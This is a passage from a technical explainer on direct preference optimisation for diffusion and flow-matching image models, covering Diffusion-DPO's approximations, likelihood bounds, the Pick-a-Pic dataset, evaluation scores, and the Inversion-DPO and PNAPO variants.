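# Preference losses on diffusion models: which assumptions fail, and on which data

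## What does a preference loss assume about the model and the data?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model on pairs of outputs in which a person has marked one as better. Training raises the model's probability of the preferred output relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It replaced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a reward model to human choices and then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers have since applied DPO to image generators, particularly diffusion and flow-matching models. Stability AI used it on Stable Diffusion 3, as Liu, Shao and colleagues note in their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024).

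The DPO loss contains the model's own probabilities for finished outputs, which are easy to compute for a language model but not for a diffusion model. Its derivation also relies on assumptions about the preference data that the usual image data only partly satisfy.

### Likelihood, with and without a cheap formula

A generative model defines a probability distribution $p(x \mid c)$ over outputs $x$ given a prompt $c$. The likelihood of an output is its value under this distribution, which is a probability for text and a probability density for images. These values are usually so large or so small that researchers work with their logarithms.

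A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Its log-likelihood is therefore a sum:

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

The network computes every term as part of its normal operation, and the total is exact. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this advantage with the slow, sequential sampling that comes with it.

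A diffusion model has no such sum. Training takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

As the noise level $t$ grows, less of the image remains in $x_t$, and at the last level $T$ almost none does. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt, and predicts the noise. The squared error of this prediction, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$, is the denoising error, and ordinary training minimizes its average over images and noise levels. Generation starts from pure noise and works back to an image in many small steps, each time drawing $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the network's noise prediction.

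The probability of one complete path from noise to image is a product of these Gaussian steps (typically a hundred to a thousand of them) and is easy to write down. The likelihood of the image is harder, because countless paths end at the same picture:

$$p(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_{0:T} \mid c)\, dx_{1:T}.$$

This integral has no closed form. The likelihood can instead be computed with a deterministic version of the sampler, a differential equation along which one can track how the density changes between noise and image. But the equation has to be solved separately for every image, and DPO would need the result for both images in every pair at every training step. Lai and colleagues add that differentiating through the whole trajectory can make the training gradients vanish or explode. The likelihood is called "intractable" because, although the model defines it, computing it during training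 takes too much computation.

Flow matching is a close relative. In its most common form the noisy image lies on a straight line between the clean image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0.$$

The network learns the velocity $v$, the direction and speed of travel along that line, again by squared error. To generate an image, one starts at a noise sample and follows the predicted velocity back to an image, with no randomness after the start. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear-DPO* that a standard flow-matching model therefore lacks even the step-by-step conditional probabilities that a diffusion model offers, and they have to rewrite the sampler as a random process before any DPO derivation can begin.

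The problem is often worse for generators that need only a few steps. Many of them define a way to draw samples but no density that can be evaluated, so *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the density from batches of generated samples.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. Suppose a reward function $r(c, x)$ measures how much people like output $x$ for prompt $c$. The tuned model $p_\theta$ should earn a high average reward without straying far from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before tuning:

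$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(c,x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's own outputs and equals zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a learned reward is accurate only around the kind of output that people compared, and because the model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

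The problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; \exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big).$$

The best model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. At $\beta = 1$, if one output's reward is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than another's, the reweighting doubles its odds against the other. The reweighting gets weaker as $\beta$ increases. The factor $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible output.

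Rafailov and colleagues' move was to read this equation backwards and solve it for the reward:

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

Any tuned model has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$, which is large for outputs that tuning has made more probable. This expression omits a term that depends only on the prompt.

What connects rewards to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x^w$ for the preferred sample and $x^l$ for the dispreferred one. Then

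$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference in reward counts. Equal rewards mean a coin flip, a lead of 1 means that people choose the better sample 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Since both samples answer the same prompt, the two $Z(c)$ terms cancel. Fitting the model to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

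$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right]\right)\right].$$

The quantity in the inner square brackets is the margin, which measures how much more the tuned model has improved over the reference on the preferred sample than on the dispreferred one.

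Take one pair with invented log-likelihoods.

| Sample | Reference model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −120 | −117 | +3 |
| Dispreferred | −118 | −119 | −1 |

The margin is 3 − (−1) = 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the logistic function of 0.4 is 0.60, so the loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51. Before training, when the two models were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. If training had instead lowered the values for both samples, the preferred one by 1 and the dispreferred one by 5, the margin would still be 4 and the loss 0.51.

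The gradient raises the log-likelihood of $x^w$ and lowers that of $x^l$, weighting each pair by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$. In the example, the logistic factor has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40. At a margin of 50, the factor would be below 0.01 and the pair would have almost no effect on training. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, their language model could degenerate.

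The obvious alternative to a preference loss is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on only the preferred samples with the ordinary loss. For an image model, that means reducing the denoising error on the preferred images. SFT is the natural baseline for DPO because it needs no reference model, no comparison and no likelihood beyond what normal training already handles.

### Four things the derivation takes for granted

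1. The log-likelihoods are computable. Each pair calls for four of them, two from the tuned model and two from the reference, and training has to differentiate the two from the tuned model. Diffusion-DPO, the standard adaptation to diffusion models, puts denoising errors in their place.

2. The labels follow one consistent preference. Bradley–Terry attaches a single number to each output. It leaves room for error, since a person may pick the sample with the lower reward, but the error has a fixed form and the odds multiply: if people choose A over B three times to one, and B over C three times to one, they must choose A over C nine times to one. Opposed tastes do not fit. If half the users want a photograph and the other half a painting, the best-fitting reward gap is zero, which describes nobody.

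3. The pairs cover what the model generates. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe the reference model itself produces both outputs, so the comparisons fall where the model puts its probability. Lai and colleagues observe that fitting a reward to pairs does not strictly require this, though pairs from a model close to the one in training make the learned reward more reliable where it will matter. If the data came from some other, unavailable model, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the preferred samples and use the result as the reference, to narrow the gap.

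4. There are enough pairs. The loss is an average over a finite collection, standing in for an expectation over all prompts, outputs and choices. One label on one pair reveals very little, since it looks the same whether people would split 55 to 45 or 99 to 1. Liu and colleagues list overfitting to the preference dataset among DPO's known limitations.

Another possible assumption is that the network is flexible enough to represent $p^*$. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* that when the network's capacity is limited, two losses with the same ideal solution can lead to different models in practice. But this issue concerns which loss to choose, and it arises even with perfect data.

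### Pick-a-Pic v2

Most published experiments with DPO on image models use one dataset, *Pick-a-Pic* (2023). To collect it, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app where anyone could type a prompt, receive two images, and choose the better one or declare a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the comparisons continued until the user changed the prompt. The team recruited users through Twitter, Discord, Reddit and similar channels and did not pay them. It regards this use of volunteers as the dataset's main virtue, because the person judging the images also knows what the prompt was for.

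The second release, Pick-a-Pic v2, is the one in common use. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) reports 959,040 pairs in its training set. The DPO loss needs a winner, so researchers usually drop the ties, which leaves 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts. *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the ties at 12% of the pairs, though the published counts imply just over 11%. Dropping them loses information about which comparisons showed users no clear difference. Kirstain and colleagues kept the ties when they trained a scoring model on the first release, counting each as half a win for either image.

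The dataset also provides less independent evidence than its number of pairs suggests. There are about 14 pairs per prompt, and successive pairs share an image because the app kept the winning image on screen. The full training set contains 1,029,802 distinct combinations of text and image, so each image appears in nearly two comparisons on average. Kirstain and colleagues gave less weight to examples from frequent prompts to avoid overfitting to a small set of them. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) gathers all the images for a prompt into one ranked group. The plain DPO loss makes neither adjustment and treats every pair as independent.

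Nothing in the data collection ensures that the rankings reflect a single consistent preference. By the time of their paper, Kirstain and colleagues had logged 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users, an average of about 150 each, and the DPO loss pools them as if they came from one person.

The images in Pick-a-Pic are a further limitation. Kirstain and colleagues report that those in the first release came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and early variants of the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with varying settings for how strongly the prompt steers the sampler. Someone who tunes a different model on these data therefore trains on out-of-domain pairs, meaning pairs that other models generated, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' recipe assumes in-domain pairs. The gap between the dataset's images and those of current models has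 widened as models improved. Li and colleagues' *Linear-DPO* switched from Pick-a-Pic to a newer dataset, with images from stronger generators, for its experiments on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow-matching model, because Pick-a-Pic's images had low resolution and limited visual quality.

### What the evaluation scores measure

Human evaluation is slow, so most papers generate images for a fixed set of prompts and score them with other models, four of which recur across papers. They report either the average score or a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the tuned model's image scores higher than the original model's.

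- PickScore estimates which image a Pick-a-Pic user would choose. Kirstain and colleagues made it by fine-tuning CLIP, a network that maps texts and images to vectors so that matching ones lie close together, on their own dataset.
- HPS, the Human Preference Score, also estimates human choice and, as *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it, also builds on CLIP. It learned from other comparisons: for the second version, HPSv2, *BalancedDPO* (2025) gives 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs of images.
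- ImageReward is a reward model that its makers trained on human feedback about image quality and fit to the prompt.
- GenEval measures whether the image contains what the prompt specifies, such as a single object, a number of objects, a colour or a spatial relation. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) breaks the results on 553 official test prompts down by these skills. Taste does not come into it.

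The three preference scores predict human preferences only moderately well. On held-out Pick-a-Pic comparisons, Kirstain and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.5% for PickScore, 66.7% for the original HPS and 61.1% for ImageReward. A comparison counted for half a point if either the label or the prediction, but not both, was a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8%, and human experts, who were the researchers' friends and colleagues, scored 68.0%. The paper's claim of "superhuman performance" rests on this comparison, but the experts did not know what the prompt's author had in mind, so their modest score partly reflects missing context. It also suggests that one person's choices are hard for anybody else to predict, which casts doubt on the loss's assumption of a common reward.

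A single score can also reflect more than one quality. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) uses PickScore to measure prompt alignment and HPSv2 to measure overall quality. But Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours a more attractive image over the one that plain CLIP selects, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt.

Even so, the scores can expose a mismatch between data and model. In the *Linear-DPO* experiments, SFT raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts from 0.2075 to 0.2137, while Diffusion-DPO raised it only to 0.2119. On SDXL, SFT lowered the score from 0.2229 to 0.2171, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 0.2271. Li and colleagues note that many of the training images came from models weaker than SDXL. SFT pulls the model toward those images whatever their quality,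 but a model trained with a loss on differences can still learn from a pair in which both images are worse than its own.

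## How is the likelihood replaced, and what does the replacement lose?

Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO replaces log-likelihoods with denoising errors in four substitutions. Several later papers restate the derivation, sometimes with the steps in a different order.

### From the DPO loss to denoising errors

The first substitution moves the reward from the finished image to the whole denoising path $x_{0:T}$, whose probability is a simple product of Gaussian steps. Diffusion-DPO gives each path a reward and takes an image's reward to be the average over the paths by which the model could have reached it. The KL penalty now also compares paths instead of images. The DPO algebra then goes through as before and leads to the loss that Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, take as their starting point (the prompt is omitted here):

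$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right)\right].$$

This is already a different loss from the original. For any image, the average log-ratio of its paths is the log-ratio of the image plus an extra term:

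$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right] = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big).$$

The extra term measures how differently the two models arrive at the same image, and it is never negative. The margin adds this term for the preferred sample and subtracts it for the rejected one, so the path loss can be higher or lower than the DPO loss on images. The bounds in later papers are bounds on the path loss.

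The second substitution avoids evaluating every denoising step. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the log-ratio of a path is a sum of $T$ terms, one for each step. Evaluating all of them for every pair would take a lot of computation. The sum equals $T$ times the average term, which could be estimated from a single random step if it were not inside the logistic function. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Since $-\log\sigma$ is convex, moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the path loss, as *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) describes.

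The bound can be loose. Suppose a path has two steps with scaled margins of 3 and −1. The loss at their average margin, 1, is 0.31, while the average of their separate losses, 0.05 and 1.31, is 0.68. The bound is exact only when every step has the same margin.

The third substitution is the most consequential. Training still has to draw the noisy images $x_t$ from $p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$, the distribution over paths that the tuned model would have followed to the image $x_0$. The sampler runs from noise to image, and we know of no efficient way to sample the paths that end at a given image. Diffusion-DPO instead draws $x_t$ from the forward process $q$, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image.

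After this step, the result may no longer bound even the path loss, because Jensen's inequality compares two ways of averaging over the same distribution, and this step changes the distribution. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the distribution first and then applies Jensen's inequality, so the inequality there bounds a loss that already contains an approximate path.

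The substitution is defensible because pretraining uses the same forward process, and the two distributions would coincide for a model that had learned to reverse it perfectly. But nothing in the loss keeps them matched once tuning changes the weights. Kang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used the forward process to estimate the KL divergence between an updated reference model and the original. Their estimate reduces to a difference between the two models' denoising losses, which can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence, so they took the absolute value.

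With $q$ in place, the average log-ratio becomes a difference between two evidence lower bounds (ELBOs). The ELBO is a computable quantity that is never greater than the log-likelihood:

$$\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] \le \log p_\theta(x_0).$$

All the steps are Gaussian, and the two models use the same variance at each one. The log-ratio at a step therefore reduces to squared distances between means, which are denoising errors multiplied by a weight $\omega_t$ that depends on the noise level. Write

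$$d(x_t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

for the amount by which the tuned model's error exceeds the reference model's. The Diffusion-DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\,\big[d(x^w_t) - d(x^l_t)\big]\Big)\right].$$

Each pair now costs four network predictions at one random noise level, two from each model.

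The fourth substitution sets $\omega_t$ to a constant. In the ELBO, this weight is given by a formula that depends on the noise schedule, but Kang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in *Linear-DPO*, report that earlier work does not use it. With a constant weight, the sum of errors is no longer the ELBO, so even an exact average over noise levels would not give a bound on the log-likelihood. The weight also multiplies $\beta$, so making it constant changes how strongly the KL penalty acts at each noise level.

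In practice $\beta$, $T$ and the weight are combined into one large factor, often in the thousands, so changes in the fourth decimal place of a denoising error are enough to separate the preferred sample from the dispreferred one. With a factor of 2,000, if the error on the preferred sample falls from 0.1500 to 0.1498 and the error on the dispreferred sample rises from 0.1400 to 0.1401, the argument of the logistic function is 0.6. The loss is then 0.44, compared with 0.69 when the trained and reference models are identical.

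### The flow-matching version

To obtain step probabilities for a flow-matching model, Li and colleagues add randomness to its sampler in a way that leaves the distribution of noisy images at every level $t$ unchanged:

$$dx_t = \left(v_t + \frac{g^2(t)}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_t\big)\right)dt + g(t)\,d\bar{w}_t.$$

Here $d\bar{w}_t$ is random noise, $g(t)$ sets its strength, and the extra term in the brackets compensates for it. A short step of this process is Gaussian, with a mean that depends only on the predicted velocity. The rest of the derivation carries over, along with all four substitutions, and gives the FlowDPO loss:

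$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FlowDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\lambda_t\,\big[d_v(x^w_t) - d_v(x^l_t)\big]\Big)\right], \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1}{2g^2(t)}\left(1+\frac{g^2(t)(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2,$$

where $d_v$ is the same difference as $d$ but with velocity errors in place of noise errors.

The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on the noise strength $g$, which the original sampler does not have. As $g$ shrinks and the process approaches the deterministic sampler, the weight grows without limit. The diffusion process that produces the same noisy images has $g^2(t) = 2t/(1-t)$. This choice gives $\lambda_t = (1-t)/t$, the smallest weight that any $g$ allows. Practitioners again usually treat $\lambda_t$ as a constant, so the choice of $g$ does not affect the loss they train with.

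### A bound that works in one direction

Suppose that the weights were exact and that training averaged over all noise levels. The surrogate would still be a lower bound on the log-likelihood, with a gap between the two:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0) = \text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) + \text{gap}_\theta(x_0), \qquad \text{gap}_\theta(x_0) \ge 0.$$

The gap between an image's log-likelihood and the variational lower bound that replaces it is the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences of noisy versions of the image. The first is the distribution the forward process produces from the image, and the second is the model's distribution over the sequences it would have followed to generate that image.

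The lower bound is useful for the preferred sample because if training raises it to −101, the log-likelihood is at least −101. Training also lowers the bound for the dispreferred sample, but this doesn't limit how high that sample's likelihood can be.

Suppose a dispreferred image has a log-likelihood of −100 and a lower bound of −105. Training lowers the bound to −115 but leaves the log-likelihood at −100, so the gap between them grows from 5 to 15. If nothing changes for the preferred image, the margin between the two images' bounds grows by 10. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting margin of zero, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the model's real preference between the images has not changed.

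The bound on the preferred sample can also rise without any increase in likelihood. It could go from −105 to −101 because the gap had narrowed, with the log-likelihood again fixed at −100. But the gap cannot fall below zero, so further increases in the bound must eventually come from the likelihood. For the dispreferred sample, the gap can widen without limit. The DPO loss requires the surrogate to track both increases and decreases in likelihood, and a lower bound guarantees neither. Using one noise level and one noise draw per pair adds random error.

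### When does a flow-matching loss equal the log-likelihood?

*When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (Han, Sun and Lin, 2026) constructs a model in which the surrogate changes while the likelihood stays fixed. Both the data and the noise are round two-dimensional Gaussian clouds, and the paper adds a rotation about the origin with strength $a$ to the ideal velocity field. Rotating a round cloud leaves it round, so the model generates the same distribution for every $a$. But the rotation moves the predicted velocities away from the straight-line targets, and the weighted flow-matching loss for a data point at the origin rises by about $a^2/3$. At $a = 3$, the surrogate would imply that the point's log-likelihood had dropped by about 3, although it had not changed.

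The training objective can also reward this useless rotation. Han and colleagues consider an objective that penalises the point at the origin and adds a penalty on $a$. When the penalty on $a$ is small enough, the best value of $a$ is not zero. The objective comes from reinforcement learning, where some methods use the difference between the old and new models' flow-matching losses as a likelihood ratio. The DPO margin contains two such differences, one for each sample, with the reference model as the old model. The penalised point corresponds to the dispreferred sample.

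Their main result is an exact equation for a single data point $x_0$:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_0) = H_\varepsilon + J_w(x_0) + G_w(x_0) + B_\varepsilon(x_0).$$

$H_\varepsilon$ is the entropy of a narrow Gaussian and does not depend on the model. $J_w$ is the flow-matching loss at the point, with weight $w(t)$ on each noise level. $B_\varepsilon$ arises because the calculation stops at a small positive noise level $\varepsilon$, and it vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The remaining term, $G_w$, depends on how the model's velocity and score (the gradient of the log-density) differ from those of the straight paths that lead to $x_0$. The flow-matching loss gives the exact log-likelihood when $G_w$ and $B_\varepsilon$ sum to zero. The result applies to straight paths with Gaussian noise and assumes the densities are smooth enough.

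Ordinary flow matching uses $w(t) = 1$, for which $G_w$ is not zero in general. The score-calibrated weight $w(t) = (1-t)/t$ makes $G_w$ zero for every data point if the network has fully learned the ideal velocity field for a fixed target distribution. The FlowDPO formula gives the same weight when $g$ matches the diffusion process.

The guarantee fails without full convergence. In a one-dimensional example, an untrained model that predicts zero velocity everywhere has a true negative log-likelihood of 0.92 at the origin, but the calibrated estimate is 0.42.

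Han and colleagues tested the equation on synthetic distributions whose densities they could compute. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated log-likelihood after training on a fixed target.

| Dimensions | Ordinary weight | Score-calibrated weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 1.294 | 0.377 |
| 32 | 19.402 | 3.012 |

The two-dimensional figures leave out a pair of interlocking crescents, for which $B_\varepsilon$ was large and the calibrated estimate was unreliable. In 32 dimensions, even the full equation had an error of about 2.6, so numerical error explains much of the error that remained with the better weight. Nobody has made the same comparison on the latent images of Stable Diffusion, which have tens of thousands of dimensions.

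In the reinforcement learning experiments, by contrast, the ordinary weight produced rewards of 0.995 in one dimension, 0.981 in two and 0.910 in 32, with mean errors in the log-ratio of 7.9, 1.6 and 1,383. With the calibrated weight, the reward in 32 dimensions fell to 0.209. Training can therefore succeed with a surrogate that is far from the true likelihood ratio, and a weight with better theoretical support can make the outcome worse. Good scores for a DPO-tuned image model are thus weak evidence that its surrogate tracks the likelihood.

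The positive result for the calibrated weight assumes a model at its optimum, and preference tuning does not meet that condition. A well-pretrained reference model may be close to the optimum. The tuned model starts at the same point but moves away as soon as training begins. The two models' residual terms cancel exactly while the models are identical, but the margin is zero then anyway.

### Recovering the path by inversion

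One repair is to estimate the path the model would have taken to produce the image. *Inversion-DPO* (Li et al.) does this by running DDIM, a deterministic diffusion sampler, backwards from the image to the noise. Each backward step needs a noise prediction at a point not yet reached, so the method uses the prediction from the adjacent step instead. This works if the predictions change little between steps, which requires many small steps.

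Given the recovered path, the four error terms of Diffusion-DPO collapse to two:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t}\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\theta(x^l_t,t) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^l_t,t)\|^2\Big]\right)\right].$$

Li and colleagues write that the log-ratio now carries no approximation error, but it is unclear which model the recovered path belongs to. Their derivation treats it as the tuned model's own, whereas their description of training has the pretrained reference model do the inversion. This matters because a difference between the two models raises the average log-ratio on a path from the tuned model but lowers it on a path from the reference. As printed, the loss also has a zero gradient when the tuned model is an exact copy of the reference, because every squared difference is then at its minimum.

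The reported gains on SDXL are still clear. Every model that uses inversion, except the one in the third row, is trained on the whole recovered path.

| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.223 | 6.07 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.227 | 6.05 |
| Inversion, one noise level per pair | 0.228 | 6.11 |
| Inversion, 20 steps | 0.228 | 6.08 |
| Inversion, 40 steps | 0.229 | 6.13 |
| Inversion, 80 steps | 0.232 | 6.24 |

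The row with one noise level per pair is the best available test of the approximation. Diffusion-DPO also trains on one noise level at a time, so this variant changes the source of the path without using more of it. It scores 0.001 higher than Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, a fifth of the full method's gain. The scores are given to only three decimals, so the unrounded difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.002. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO and both versions of Inversion-DPO scored 0.212.

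Even the small gain may not come entirely from a more accurate path, because the loss also has a different form. The other four fifths of the total gain appear only when training uses the whole path. More inversion steps make the recovered path more accurate but also add noise levels to the sum, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

The Diffusion-DPO baseline is not a perfect match either. When Li and colleagues retrained it, it reached 0.2245 after 2,000 steps, so the 0.227 in the table probably belongs to the publicly released model, which had a different training budget. They claim that their method trains more than twice as fast because the 20-step inversion model reached 0.2247 after 1,000 steps. This comparison counts training steps, not computing time. Each step also requires inverting both images, and they list the extra computation as a limitation.

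In a study, ten participants preferred Inversion-DPO to Diffusion-DPO in 72.7% of choices and to untuned SDXL in 66.5%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the participants liked Diffusion-DPO less than the untuned model, although Diffusion-DPO has the higher PickScore.

### Storing the noise that made the image

If the training images come from the model itself, the starting noise can be saved instead of reconstructed. Lu and colleagues do this in Prior Noise-Aware Preference Optimization (PNAPO), a method for flow-matching models, whose paths from noise to image are nearly straight. For each of 20,000 prompts, they generated two images with the model they wanted to tune and saved the noise sample each one started from. They used the scoring model HPSv2.1 to choose the preferred image.

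Training then draws $x_t$ from the straight line between the image and its own noise $x_T$. Ordinary FlowDPO instead connects the image to a random noise sample, from which the model would almost certainly have generated a different image. The loss otherwise has the same form as FlowDPO with a constant weight.

Lu and colleagues argue that this always gives a closer approximation to the model's paths, because it removes the error in the endpoint $x_T$. Their argument also requires the straight line to fit the path from the true noise at least about as well as it would fit paths from random noise. This is plausible when paths are nearly straight, but it is not guaranteed in general. The saved noise is also paired with its image under the model before tuning, so the pair goes out of date as tuning changes the image that the noise leads to.

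The PNAPO paper tests the method on FLUX.1-dev, a large flow-matching image generator, and on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. FLUX scored 0.65 on GenEval before training, 0.66 after Diffusion-DPO and 0.69 after PNAPO. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 0.68, 0.69 and 0.73 in the same order, and PNAPO's largest improvement over Diffusion-DPO on that model was in counting objects, from 0.60 to 0.71.

PNAPO's second change, which is unrelated to the path, is to vary $\beta$ during training. A pair with a larger difference in HPSv2.1 score gets a larger $\beta$, and the overall level of $\beta$ falls by half between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The following results on FLUX separate the two changes, with PickScore and HPSv2.1 multiplied by 100.

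| Training on FLUX | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 |
| Stored noise only | 23.06 | 31.08 | 1.201 |
| Variable $\beta$ only | 23.00 | 30.96 | 1.197 |
| Both (PNAPO) | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 |

Stored noise alone accounts for 0.09 of the 0.22 gain in PickScore, 0.24 of the 0.87 gain in HPSv2.1 and half of the gain in ImageReward. More than half of the HPSv2.1 gain appears only when both changes are combined. HPSv2.1 is also the least independent of the three scores, because the same model labelled the pairs and controlled $\beta$. There are no GenEval results for either change alone, so the rise from 0.66 to 0.69 cannot be divided between them.

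PNAPO and Diffusion-DPO differ more in training compute than in scores. PNAPO took 35.2 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours for FLUX and 20.8 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, while Diffusion-DPO took 422.4 and 249.6, twelve times as much in both cases. Both losses use four network predictions per pair, so the reduction must come mainly from training on fewer pairs or for fewer passes. PNAPO also requires generating 40,000 images at 50 sampling steps each, which someone with an existing dataset would not have to do.

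Stored noise also reduces random variation in the loss, which could explain part of its gain. Diffusion-DPO draws a new noise sample each time an image appears, so the image's target changes, while PNAPO keeps the target fixed. The comparison on FLUX therefore cannot show whether the model benefited from this reduction or from a more accurate path.

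## How much does random error in the likelihood estimate matter?

Diffusion-DPO estimates a pair's margin at one random noise level, so another draw would give a different margin for the same two images. These errors would cancel out over many steps if the loss were linear in the margin, but they leave a bias because the logistic loss is curved.

Suppose a pair's true scaled margin (the margin times $\beta$) is 2, and each draw gives one of two estimates with equal probability. In every row below, the two estimates average to 2. The gradient weight, $\sigma(-\text{scaled margin})$, determines how strongly the pair affects training.

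| The two estimates | Average loss | Average gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 (no error) | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| −2 and 6 | 1.06 | 0.44 |

In the last row, the tuned model already ranks the pair correctly, but noise raises the average loss above the 0.69 of an untrained model and gives the pair nearly four times its proper weight. If the true margin were −2, errors of the same size would lower the weight from 0.88 to 0.56. Noise always raises the average loss, but it pushes the weights toward one half, so training distinguishes less between pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it still gets wrong.

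In Diffusion-DPO, this bias is the slack in Jensen's inequality. Averaging several draws before applying the logistic function reduces it. A larger batch does not remove it, because every pair in the batch has the same bias.

### How a masked diffusion model writes text

The most direct analyses of this problem concern diffusion language models. A masked diffusion model starts from a prompt followed by mask symbols. The network predicts a token for every masked position at once, the sampler keeps some of the predictions (often the most confident ones), and the network then predicts the rest given those tokens. Training masks a random subset of the tokens in a text and teaches the network to recover them. Masking takes the place of the Gaussian noise used for images.

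The likelihood of an answer is intractable because the model can fill in the positions in many different orders. A ten-token answer has 3,628,800 of them even if the sampler reveals one token at a time, and an exact calculation would have to average over them all. The ELBO needs only random maskings. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a prompt $c$, one version is

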